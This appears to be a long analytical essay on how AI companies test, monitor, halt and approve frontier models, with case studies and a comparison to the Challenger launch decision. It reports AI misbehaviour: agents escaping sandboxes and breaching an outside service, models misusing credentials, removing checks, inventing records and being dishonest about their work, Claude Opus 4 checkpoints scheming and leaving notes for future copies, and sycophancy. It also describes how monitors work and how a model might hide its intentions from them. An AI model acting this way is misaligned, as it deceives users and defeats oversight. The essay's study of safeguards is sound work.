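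卜 writes in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the safety case for a reinforcement learning run must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

A model may learn to cheat if a faulty training task rewards cheating. OpenAI therefore recommends that AI agents and people check the training tasks, and that staff adjust the graders to penalise attempts to exploit them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes two further precautions. Staff should track how often the model recognises that it is in a test, and the run should be blocked if that rate reaches a set level. The automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning could learn to hide its intentions from monitors.

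For containment, staff should attack the sandboxes with checkpoints from the frontier training runs themselves, after a safety analysis. They should also attack any service the model could reach during training, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. For monitoring, OpenAI wants a system with high recall, meaning it catches nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If an urgent alert gets no response within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

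Once the training team has written its case, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and sets out both in a dissent report. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run.

The veto makes this process stricter than OpenAI's published launch procedure, in which the SAG only advises. A head of safety acting alone could stop a training run but might have no power to stop the launch of the resulting model. OpenAI may have found it easier to grant vetoes over training because no customer is waiting for a particular run. Delays are still expensive, and the leaders who hold the vetoes are company insiders.

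The dissent report should help because the training team knows the run best but also has the most reason to want it approved. The report's value will depend on how much time the dissenter gets and whether they can write harshly about colleagues' work without harming their own career. OpenAI also tries to give the training team a stake in safety by making the senior people in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case and for responding to incidents, and by considering this in their performance reviews.

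A safety case can also lapse. 卜 reports that if staff find a new security flaw that might invalidate it, they have to start a prepared plan to pause every affected training run. Most launch documents have no such condition. A company that adopted this condition for launches would list the assumptions behind its approval, such as "outsiders have found no universal jailbreak", and decide beforehand what to withdraw if one failed.

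OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from thezvi, is unsure that the plan would be enough but suggests that full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

By November OpenAI had built one of the requirements into its software. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). This makes it harder to start a job without approval, but it doesn't show whether the safety case's argument is sound. The September guidelines cover training but not internal or external deployment, for which OpenAI has published less detail about what a reviewer must see.

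### A review before employees get the model

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal alignment review before making an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model widely available to employees, according to the model's April system card. The company had not done this for any previous model. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems.

A day is long enough to run automated tests and read some of the transcripts, but not to observe many long jobs, where some failures first appear. OpenAI's long-running model published results on a public site against instructions, a problem nobody had noticed during the existing evaluations. A short review is therefore better suited to deciding whether a few dozen employees can start using a model under close monitoring than to deciding whether everyone can use it freely.

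Companies also have a safety reason to keep this review from taking too long: employees who use a model for real work find faults that testers miss, and safety researchers may need the model for their own work. A company can get much of this benefit by first giving a small group access with limited permissions, then widening access as the evidence improves.

### How fast people have to respond

Once a model is running, staff need to detect a problem, decide whether it is real, and stop the model if necessary. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring backed by human responders. Activation probes check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. A second model then reviews the monitored model's reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can read the full record of a job to decide whether a person needs to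 intervene.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. Its 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm then begins. A system called Control Room can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If every step takes as long as its target allows, the model stops after:

30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds = 60 minutes and 35 seconds

OpenAI replayed the record of the July incident through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if responders had taken their full 30 minutes, they would have had more than 29 hours left before the breach.

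The replay is encouraging, but a new incident would be a harder test. The staff who improved the monitors already knew what had happened in July, and another group of agents might do its damage in an hour. The September incident is better evidence because nobody had planned it. The monitors flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Control Room gives each research job an identification number. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that number still has permission. If a researcher or a monitor has cancelled the job, the request fails. The 35-second delay arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

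The check is in the software that runs the models because researchers write their own code for each job and change it often. A stop button in that code might be missing from a job that needed it. Control Room also "fails closed", meaning that if the service breaks down, models produce nothing until it recovers. Researchers lose some time during an outage, but an attacker can't get around the check by disabling the service.

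Cancelling a job doesn't undo what an agent has already done. CIOL points out that the research program around the model may also keep running, although it gets no more output from the model. OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or said how often staff have used it or how often false alerts have stopped a job.

The number of false alerts affects how carefully people respond. Suppose a company runs 100,000 jobs a day and its monitors wrongly flag one in a thousand. Checking those 100 false alerts at 30 minutes each would take 50 hours of staff time a day. A team with less time than that would have to check faster or pause more harmless work, and might start to assume that alerts are false. A release plan should therefore include the number of responders as well as the response time.

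Control Room covers research. The systems that serve customers are more centralised, and Raj reports that OpenAI already had ways to take down a model there. Stopping a public model affects many people who did nothing wrong, so the operating team also needs smaller measures, such as suspending one account or switching off one tool. The team needs to know who can order each measure at night.

### From a test result to a working safeguard

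An uncertain safety finding can lead to a lot of operating work, as it did when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. As a precaution, it launched the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections in its policy that it had not used before.

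Anthropic's announcement described two groups of measures. To limit misuse, the company ran real-time classifiers that checked what users sent and what the model wrote, and blocked a narrow range of dangerous content. It also looked for jailbreaks, paid outsiders to report them, and used the ones it found to train better classifiers. To make the model harder to steal, the company used more than 100 security controls. Some required a second person's approval for sensitive access, and others limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights.

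One sentence in a capability report can therefore create permanent work for several teams. Biologists have to tell engineers what the classifier should block. Someone has to limit how many harmless chemistry questions it may block by mistake, investigate reported jailbreaks, and decide when to retrain it. As with OpenAI's precautions for GPT-5, staff must have built much of this before the company finished assessing the model.

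A more recent case shows how a company can measure whether a new safeguard works. In adversarial distillation, someone trains their own model on another company's outputs without permission. The new model can acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the company was especially concerned about attackers extracting a model's private reasoning, which may contain useful information that the final answer omits. OpenAI combined model training, classifiers and restrictions on its developer service to prevent this.

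It then had automated attackers adapt their attempts to the defences. On average, the attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones.

Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two measurements, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. This hardly matters to staff who run GPT-6.2 Astra with the same safeguards, but it would if they moved those safeguards to an older model and expected the same 0.2%. The result also comes from OpenAI's own test, and an average can hide one method that works much more often than the rest.

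Testers also have to attack the complete product. The US government's CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and later tested the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws but at first thought attackers couldn't use them. It later found that attackers could exploit the flaws by combining them with an attack that manipulated the AI agent itself. The full attack succeeded about half the time. Teams that tested the software and the model separately might have missed it, because it depended on weaknesses in both.

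### What a small release can reveal

Releasing a model gradually lets a company find faults while few people are exposed to them. Employees usually get the model first, but they are not typical users. OpenAI notes that its internal use reflects its researchers' workflows, so findings may not generalise elsewhere. If engineers code with a model for a month without trouble, that is weak evidence of how it will respond to a distressed teenager or a fraudster.

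Rare failures may also need more use than employees can provide. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one session out of 100,000, and each session is independent. The chance that the failure appears at least once in n sessions is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n

With 10,000 staff sessions, the chance of at least one failure is about 10%, so the company would most likely see none. It would need about 300,000 sessions to raise that chance to 95%, and a monitor would still have to notice the failure. If the monitor catches half of such failures, the company needs about 600,000 sessions for a 95% chance of detecting at least one.

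Each step therefore needs a minimum amount of use before the next one begins, and a list of findings that would stop the expansion. Otherwise a company might widen access because a week passed without reported problems, even though too few people had used the model for problems to be likely to show up. A gradual release also can't justify exposing the public to a failure so severe that it would be unacceptable even once. The company has to test for those failures and prevent them before launch.

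### Changes after testing

A newer version of a model can behave worse than the last one. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, less than a month after it launched GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, that the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse at asking permission before continuing with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. If OpenAI had relied on the earlier model's results, it could have missed both problems.

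A product can also change without new training. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers users on the social network X. Grok failed twice in 2025 after changes to the software and instructions around the model.

On 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's standing instructions so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. xAI said that the change broke its internal policies and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

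In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code that ran before requests reached the underlying language model, and said the fault was independent of the model itself. The update had activated old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which made Grok repeat extremist views from users' posts. The update was active for 16 hours, although xAI had promised constant monitoring two months earlier.

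Even an excellent safety evaluation of the model would not have prevented either failure, because testers would have evaluated Grok with different instructions or code from those xAI's customers were using.

Change control is a set of rules about who may alter a live system and what they must check first. xAI already had a review process in May, but it also needed software that rejected any change without a second person's approval. If someone had found a way around that block, an automatic comparison of the live instructions with the approved ones could have raised an alarm within minutes.

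The July failure called for a different precaution because xAI blamed a faulty update and did not report a breach of the rules. Staff needed to test the code around the model together with the model itself. Before the update went live, they could have run the whole system on a sample of posts, including extremist ones, and compared the replies with those from the previous version. They could then have released the update to a small share of users and set the system to return to the old code automatically if the number of abusive replies rose.

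| What changes | Which earlier results may no longer apply | What staff should do before a full release |
|---|---|---|
| The model, through further training | Tests of ability and behaviour | Repeat the tests and compare with the last full assessment |
| Standing instructions | Tests of behaviour and refusals | Get a second approval and rerun the tests with the new wording |
| Tools or connections to other services | Tests of agents and product security | Attack the complete product again |
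| A filter or monitor | Measurements of that safeguard | Repeat the jailbreak tests and count false alarms |
| Code that prepares what the model reads | Tests of the complete product | Compare old and new replies, then release to a few users |

Full tests for every small edit would take too long, and staff would look for ways to avoid them. A company can run the quick checks automatically on every change and save the full tests for changes that affect a safeguard, give the model new access, or shift a score by more than a set amount. A team that discovers a live jailbreak shouldn't have to wait days to block it, so the company also needs an emergency route that lets staff make the change first and have someone review it within a day.

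### Returning live findings to researchers

Staff who monitor a live model learn things that its original testers could not have known. To use what the staff learn, researchers have to turn incidents into tests they can run on the next model. Researchers need a full record of each incident, including the model's instructions and tools. They also need to work out which details mattered, or the test may detect only an exact repeat.

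During reinforcement learning, OpenAI staff track how often monitors flag the model and use the trend to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. The company has also extended its replays of past conversations to agents. Another model imitates the tools' responses, so the new agent can try different actions without affecting a real system. Comparing two models on replays is fairer than comparing their ordinary use, because both face the same tasks. But a model may notice inconsistencies in the imitated responses and behave as it would in a test.

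OpenAI also gives other AI agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. These auditors change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in the existing tests, researchers confirm it and build a fixed evaluation to compare models and check whether a remedy has worked.

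Live records give an incomplete picture of a model. Monitors miss some misbehaviour, and users and tasks change from month to month, so a fall in reported incidents may have nothing to do with the model. Safeguards can also hide evidence. If a filter blocks a dangerous request before it reaches the model, the operating team never learns whether the model would have refused. The team may see few harmful answers and conclude that it can loosen the filter, even though the filter kept the number low. Researchers can check how the model would respond by running some of the blocked requests through it in a closed environment.

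Under OpenAI's September guidelines, researchers investigating a serious incident should look for causes in the training itself, for example by removing one element and repeating part of the run. Employees can apply to see the original records and samples from the misaligned model. The company is supposed to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ends.

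A finding from live use may also mean that the launch decision was wrong. In its 2025 summary of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI made an ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, but it gave no deadline. The first person to see the evidence may be an analyst reading abuse reports, who may not know what assumptions the launch depended on. If the operating team has a copy of those assumptions and the name of someone who can reopen the decision, the analyst can recognise when a report contradicts one and will know whom to tell.

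## How a tester's warning reaches, or fails to reach, the launch decision

A tester who notices a fault before launch, much like an analyst who reads abuse reports afterwards, needs the warning to reach someone who has the power to act and will take it seriously.

A warning can fail to influence the launch decision in four ways. The company may have no test for the problem, so nobody collects evidence of it. Someone may leave out a tester's caveat when summarising the report for a superior. The people deciding may give a good score more weight than a tester's impression. Or a team may skip the review where the warning would have come up. These failures need different remedies, since a new test doesn't stop a team from skipping the review, and even strict reviewers can't consider a problem nobody looked for.

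### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-documented case in AI, OpenAI lacked a test for the problem and gave testers' impressions less weight than other evidence. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to it, and by Friday every user had it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and tried to please them too much. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

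In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed itself for paying too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave a much fuller account three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies like those that had earned a thumbs-up from ChatGPT users, and people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

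Before launch, the update's results generally looked good in offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts. Results also looked good in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

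Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their complaint was vague, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work had not become part of the release process.

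The user trial could not fill this gap. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves someone in distress, and the new model makes all of those conversations worse. Even if all those users switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, overall approval would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, and a one-point gain elsewhere would hide the drop. Approval is an even less reliable measure of sycophancy, because a person in distress may well give a flattering reply a thumbs-up.

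OpenAI then had to decide whether what it called "subjective flags" were enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update, citing positive reactions from users who had tried the model, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

On Sunday, after two days of monitoring, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

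Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule the vibe checks. That seems right about this launch, but a company that stopped for every uneasy tester might release very little. How much a vague complaint should count depends on how often the testers are right. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers complain about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones (all three numbers are invented). The chance that an update they complain about is faulty is:

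(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

A 31% chance that the testers are right is probably too low to justify canceling an update, but it easily justifies spending a few days finding out what bothers them. Good scores should lower that chance only if the tests can detect the fault. OpenAI's tests did not measure sycophancy, so the results would have looked about as good whether the testers were right or wrong.

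Both accounts come from OpenAI, which has not published how many testers complained, who made the decision, or how often similar complaints had been false alarms. The company had little reason to invent the complaints, though, since they make its decision look worse.

### What happened to the promised changes

OpenAI promised a number of changes to its process. Outsiders can check some of them.

| What OpenAI promised in spring 2025 | Public evidence since |
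|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 includes sycophancy scores |
| Treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because it was less honest about its work |
| Block launches on qualitative signals even when user trials look good | No known public case in which impressions alone stopped a launch |
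| Sometimes offer an optional "alpha" phase to users who want to give feedback | A partial match: OpenAI gave some users a limited preview of GPT-5.6, but used it to test safeguards |
| Give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision | Outsiders can't observe this |
| Explain the known limitations of even small updates | Mixed for large launches: OpenAI added one important limitation to GPT-6 Astra's system card six days late |

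The evidence is strongest that OpenAI added the missing sycophancy test. In the GPT-5 system card, it reported scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. It also reported that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early measurements of live use. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but they show that it used the test on a major release.

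The promise to act on qualitative signals is the one that would have changed the decision in April 2025. It is also among the hardest to verify, because a company that delays an update when a tester is uneasy has no reason to announce the delay.

A test for sycophancy doesn't cover other unexpected faults. The long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 also misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed, but this time employees found the problem before the public had access to it.

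### The joint safety board and the India trial

A warning is even less likely to reach the launch decision if nobody holds the review. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021. OpenAI explained in 2023 that the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability, and that GPT-4 was the first deployment to qualify.

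Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, claimed in a June 2024 New York Times article, republished by NZ Herald, that Microsoft had bypassed this process. He said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did this without the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the trial through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

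Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed this, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that Microsoft first released GPT-4-based technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it. Microsoft reportedly withdrew this denial after the article appeared and acknowledged that some tests had used an early version of GPT-4 that the board had not reviewed.

Later accounts support the central claim. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, that Microsoft gave users in India an early ChatGPT model before finishing the mandatory safety review. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that the requirement was more or less ignored. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that OpenAI had advised against the trial. Kokotajlo's account doesn't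 include that detail. Because the detail would shift more of the blame to Microsoft, it needs better support than one second-hand report.

The evidence that the trial went ahead without the required approval is fairly strong, although Kokotajlo and Hilton are not neutral witnesses. Both signed a 2024 open letter that criticised AI companies for secrecy. Kokotajlo was also repeating what he had heard. A review might not have stopped the trial, and Kokotajlo thought that safety procedures at OpenAI rarely slowed anything down.

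OpenAI's board also did not learn of the trial through the normal route. According to the New Yorker, an employee pulled the director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing.

### Approvals that changed on the way to the board

Clear public cases of a summary omitting a caveat are harder to find, because outsiders need to see both the original finding and the version decision-makers received. One episode at OpenAI comes close. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by journalist Keach Hagey.

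IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays a similar account from one of the New Yorker's reporters, in which Toner asked for the documentation and found that the most controversial features had no approval. The directors heard of three approvals when there was one, but these accounts don't establish whether Altman misunderstood the decision, oversimplified it or misled them.

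### The night before Challenger

How a warning failed to reach the people deciding on a launch is much better documented for the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986, than for AI models. A presidential commission led by William Rogers interviewed more than 160 people and obtained the documents from both NASA and its contractor. No outside body has investigated an AI launch decision with that kind of access.

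On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching the next day. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had leaked past some of the seals. The engineers advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, and they expected them to be at about 29°F (−2°C) in the morning.

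Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, challenged the recommendation on a conference call. Thiokol's staff asked for a break to discuss it privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, said they had to make a management decision, and told the vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. About half an hour after the break began, Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

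Thiokol faxed NASA a signed page to confirm this. In it, the company described the temperature data as inconclusive and acknowledged that cold O-rings would be harder, but did not mention that the engineers still objected.

Later that night, two of the Marshall managers, Stanley Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy, spoke to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme at the next level up. They discussed ice on the launch pad and bad weather for the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the argument over the O-rings because Reinartz considered it settled at his level. Aldrich and Jesse Moore, who made the final launch decision, did not know before the launch that Thiokol had at first recommended a delay. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the decision-makers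 had known all the facts.

The engineers also presented their evidence in a way that made it look weaker than it was. They concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which included one launched at 75°F, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The commission looked at the flights without damage as well. Of 20 flights at 66°F or above, three had heat damage to the O-rings. All four flights at 63°F or below had it. If temperature were irrelevant, the chance that seven damaged flights out of 24 would include all four of the coldest is:

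C(7, 4) ÷ C(24, 4) = 35 ÷ 10,626 ≈ 0.003

That is about one in 300. This calculation benefits from hindsight, since the commission knew where to draw the line between warm and cold flights. But the engineers had the same records, and the comparison would have given them a much better answer to managers who called the data inconclusive. AI testers can make the same mistake if they pass on a few alarming transcripts without saying how many runs were normal or how the previous model behaved on the same tasks.

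In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to treat O-ring damage as normal because earlier flights had survived it. She disputed the idea that managers had knowingly broken the rules. If she is right, more honest managers might have made the same decision. An AI company could come to accept cheating in the same way if each model cheats a little more than the last and nothing terrible happens.

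The GPT-4o case is comparable in where the burden of proof fell. Thiokol's engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but this time they had to prove that it was unsafe. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position once the company asked whether their impressions were enough to stop an update with good scores.

The comparison with the Challenger launch is weaker on what the decision-makers knew. By OpenAI's account, the people who approved the GPT-4o update knew about the complaints and overruled them, whereas Aldrich and Moore never heard the Thiokol engineers' objection. Those engineers also had a physical explanation and a specific temperature limit, while OpenAI's testers had only a feeling that something was off.

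The largest difference is that OpenAI could restore the old model in about a day. That makes it more reasonable to launch a chatbot update despite some doubts than to launch a shuttle, although restoring the old model doesn't undo a decision a user made on the chatbot's bad advice. Some AI releases are much harder to reverse. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies.

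### Warnings that companies acted on

In spring 2025, Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it internally or externally. The model schemed and deceived at high rates in Apollo's tests. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating software. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

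Anthropic kept training the model. It had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and connected it to a broader problem with early versions, which were too willing to follow harmful standing instructions. This was partly because staff had accidentally left out a set of training data meant to prevent it. Anthropic launched a later version on 22 May 2025. In the system card, it said it was fairly confident that the worst behaviour was much reduced, based on internal tests repeated on many checkpoints. The card includes no second verdict from Apollo on the launched version.

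Anthropic did not release the checkpoint that Apollo warned about, and it published the warning, which it could have tried to keep private. The case is weaker evidence of what a company will do under pressure, because Apollo had tested an early version that would have had more training anyway, so its advice was probably easy for Anthropic to follow. A warning about the final checkpoint, a few days before launch, would have been a harder test.

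OpenAI's September 2026 decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came much closer to a launch. The company had planned to release the model in October and put it into ChatGPT and Codex, but dropped the plan because the model was less honest about its work than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

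Jain said that the new model was also less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, an improvement that customers would have noticed. But an agent that pushes through every obstacle will sometimes push through one that it should have respected. On a test that measured only completed tasks, the new model would have looked like an improvement, much as GPT-4o did when judged by user approval. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, notes that the decision to shelve the release came just before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company had previously shown new products.

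This warning was probably easier to act on than the one about GPT-4o because the testers had measured results that they could compare with the previous model's, and because OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with agents that exceeded their limits. After the break-in at Hugging Face, another such agent in public use would have badly embarrassed the company. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was a different model from the one that had reached the internet during training on 20 September, so OpenAI was not simply withdrawing a model that had already caused an incident.

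OpenAI planned to find the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its standards. The system cards for the later GPT-6.2 cover whether agents conceal obstacles from users, a problem similar to one of GPT-6.1's faults.

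OpenAI has not published the scores that led to the decision, the level the model failed to reach, or what the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company with taking its duty to limit harm seriously but objects that a private company should not make the decision. If OpenAI had launched the model with the same test results, the public might not have known there was anything to object to.

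### Practices that keep a warning intact

The most direct way to keep a tester's warning from getting lost is to attach it, in the tester's own words, to the launch recommendation. In the Challenger case, the fax recorded Thiokol's final position in favour of launching and some of the technical points, but it didn't mention that two engineers who had worked on the seals still opposed the launch. A sentence saying so would have given an official who read the fax a reason to ask questions.

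A written objection needs to reach people who don't already know about it. Boisjoly sent Lund a memo in July 1985 warning that the O-ring problem could kill people. Six months later, the officials who made the final decision had not heard his objection to the Challenger launch. OpenAI's dissent reports for training runs go further than a memo because the training team has to reply and senior leaders see both sides. OpenAI has not published a case in which a dissent report changed a decision. A similar report for launches could include objections from anyone who tested the model, as well as from an appointed critic, who may not know what a tester has noticed.

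When a warning goes directly to the decision-maker, nobody in between can shorten or soften it. OpenAI's December 2023 plan had the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) send its reports to leadership and the board at the same time, according to ETV Bharat. Directors could then compare the chief executive's summary with the original. The 2025 framework doesn't guarantee that directors hear about a disagreement in time. The India trial and the three enhancements support sending the board the documents themselves, because in each case the directors learned the facts from somebody other than the chief executive.

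A board can't read every tester's notes, so testers' direct access to it needs limits. A company could reserve that access for objections that the launch team has already heard and rejected. Testers also need to be able to use it without harming their careers. The 2024 open letter called for a way to report safety concerns anonymously, and an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company already had an anonymous integrity hotline. Legal protection for employees matters too, but testers also need someone who is obliged to listen to their concerns.

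Outside testers can keep a warning intact by publishing it. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that, under Apollo's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

A company can agree in advance to investigate briefly when several experienced testers report a concern that nobody can yet measure. Before the GPT-4o launch, for example, the uneasy testers might have spent two days writing prompts in which a user was plainly wrong, angry or about to do something rash, and compared the old model's replies with the new one's. OpenAI wrote tests after its long-running model misbehaved, which is some evidence that staff can turn such concerns into tests. But those tests were easier to write because employees had already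 seen the model fail in specific ways.

None of these practices works if a team can skip the review. OpenAI's research software now requires an approved safety case before an agent job can start, which is harder to overlook than a rule in a policy document. A similar check for launches would block public access to a model on the servers until an approval was recorded. This would be more difficult when a partner company runs its own copy of the model, as Microsoft may have done in India. The developer would have to build the check into what it hands over, or rely on the partner to ask first.

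## Commercial pressure on testing and release decisions

Commercial pressure could cause any of these failures, from a missing test to a skipped review, but outsiders can rarely observe it. Company documents are reliable about the rules but seldom give a commercial motive, since a manager who shortens a test to beat a rival has little reason to put that in writing. Named witnesses risk their reputations on what they claim. The reliability of anonymous reports depends on how well a journalist checked them, and an allegation in a lawsuit is one side's account until a court tests it.

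### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, a year before the sycophantic update, was its first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. That July, the Washington Post reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance and that some safety staff felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet it. The newspaper, which relied on three anonymous sources, also reported that the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and that testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints.

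A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests were done in a single week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said the team had enough time to complete them. In April he had agreed on a fallback plan with executives, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

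The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because it let the company keep its date without having to launch a model that had failed. But it could work only if somebody recognised an alarming result in time, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

That September, the Wall Street Journal article *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* described the same launch. According to Beebom, the article reported that researchers had nine days, worked 20 hours a day and could not double-check their results. Altman wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, and OpenAI launched a day ahead of it. Later work found that GPT-4o exceeded the company's standards for persuasion.

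OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published that August, rated the model "medium" for persuasion. The 2023 framework allowed a launch at medium, so the rating would not have stopped the release. If the rating had been one level higher, OpenAI would have discovered the problem after the model was in public use.

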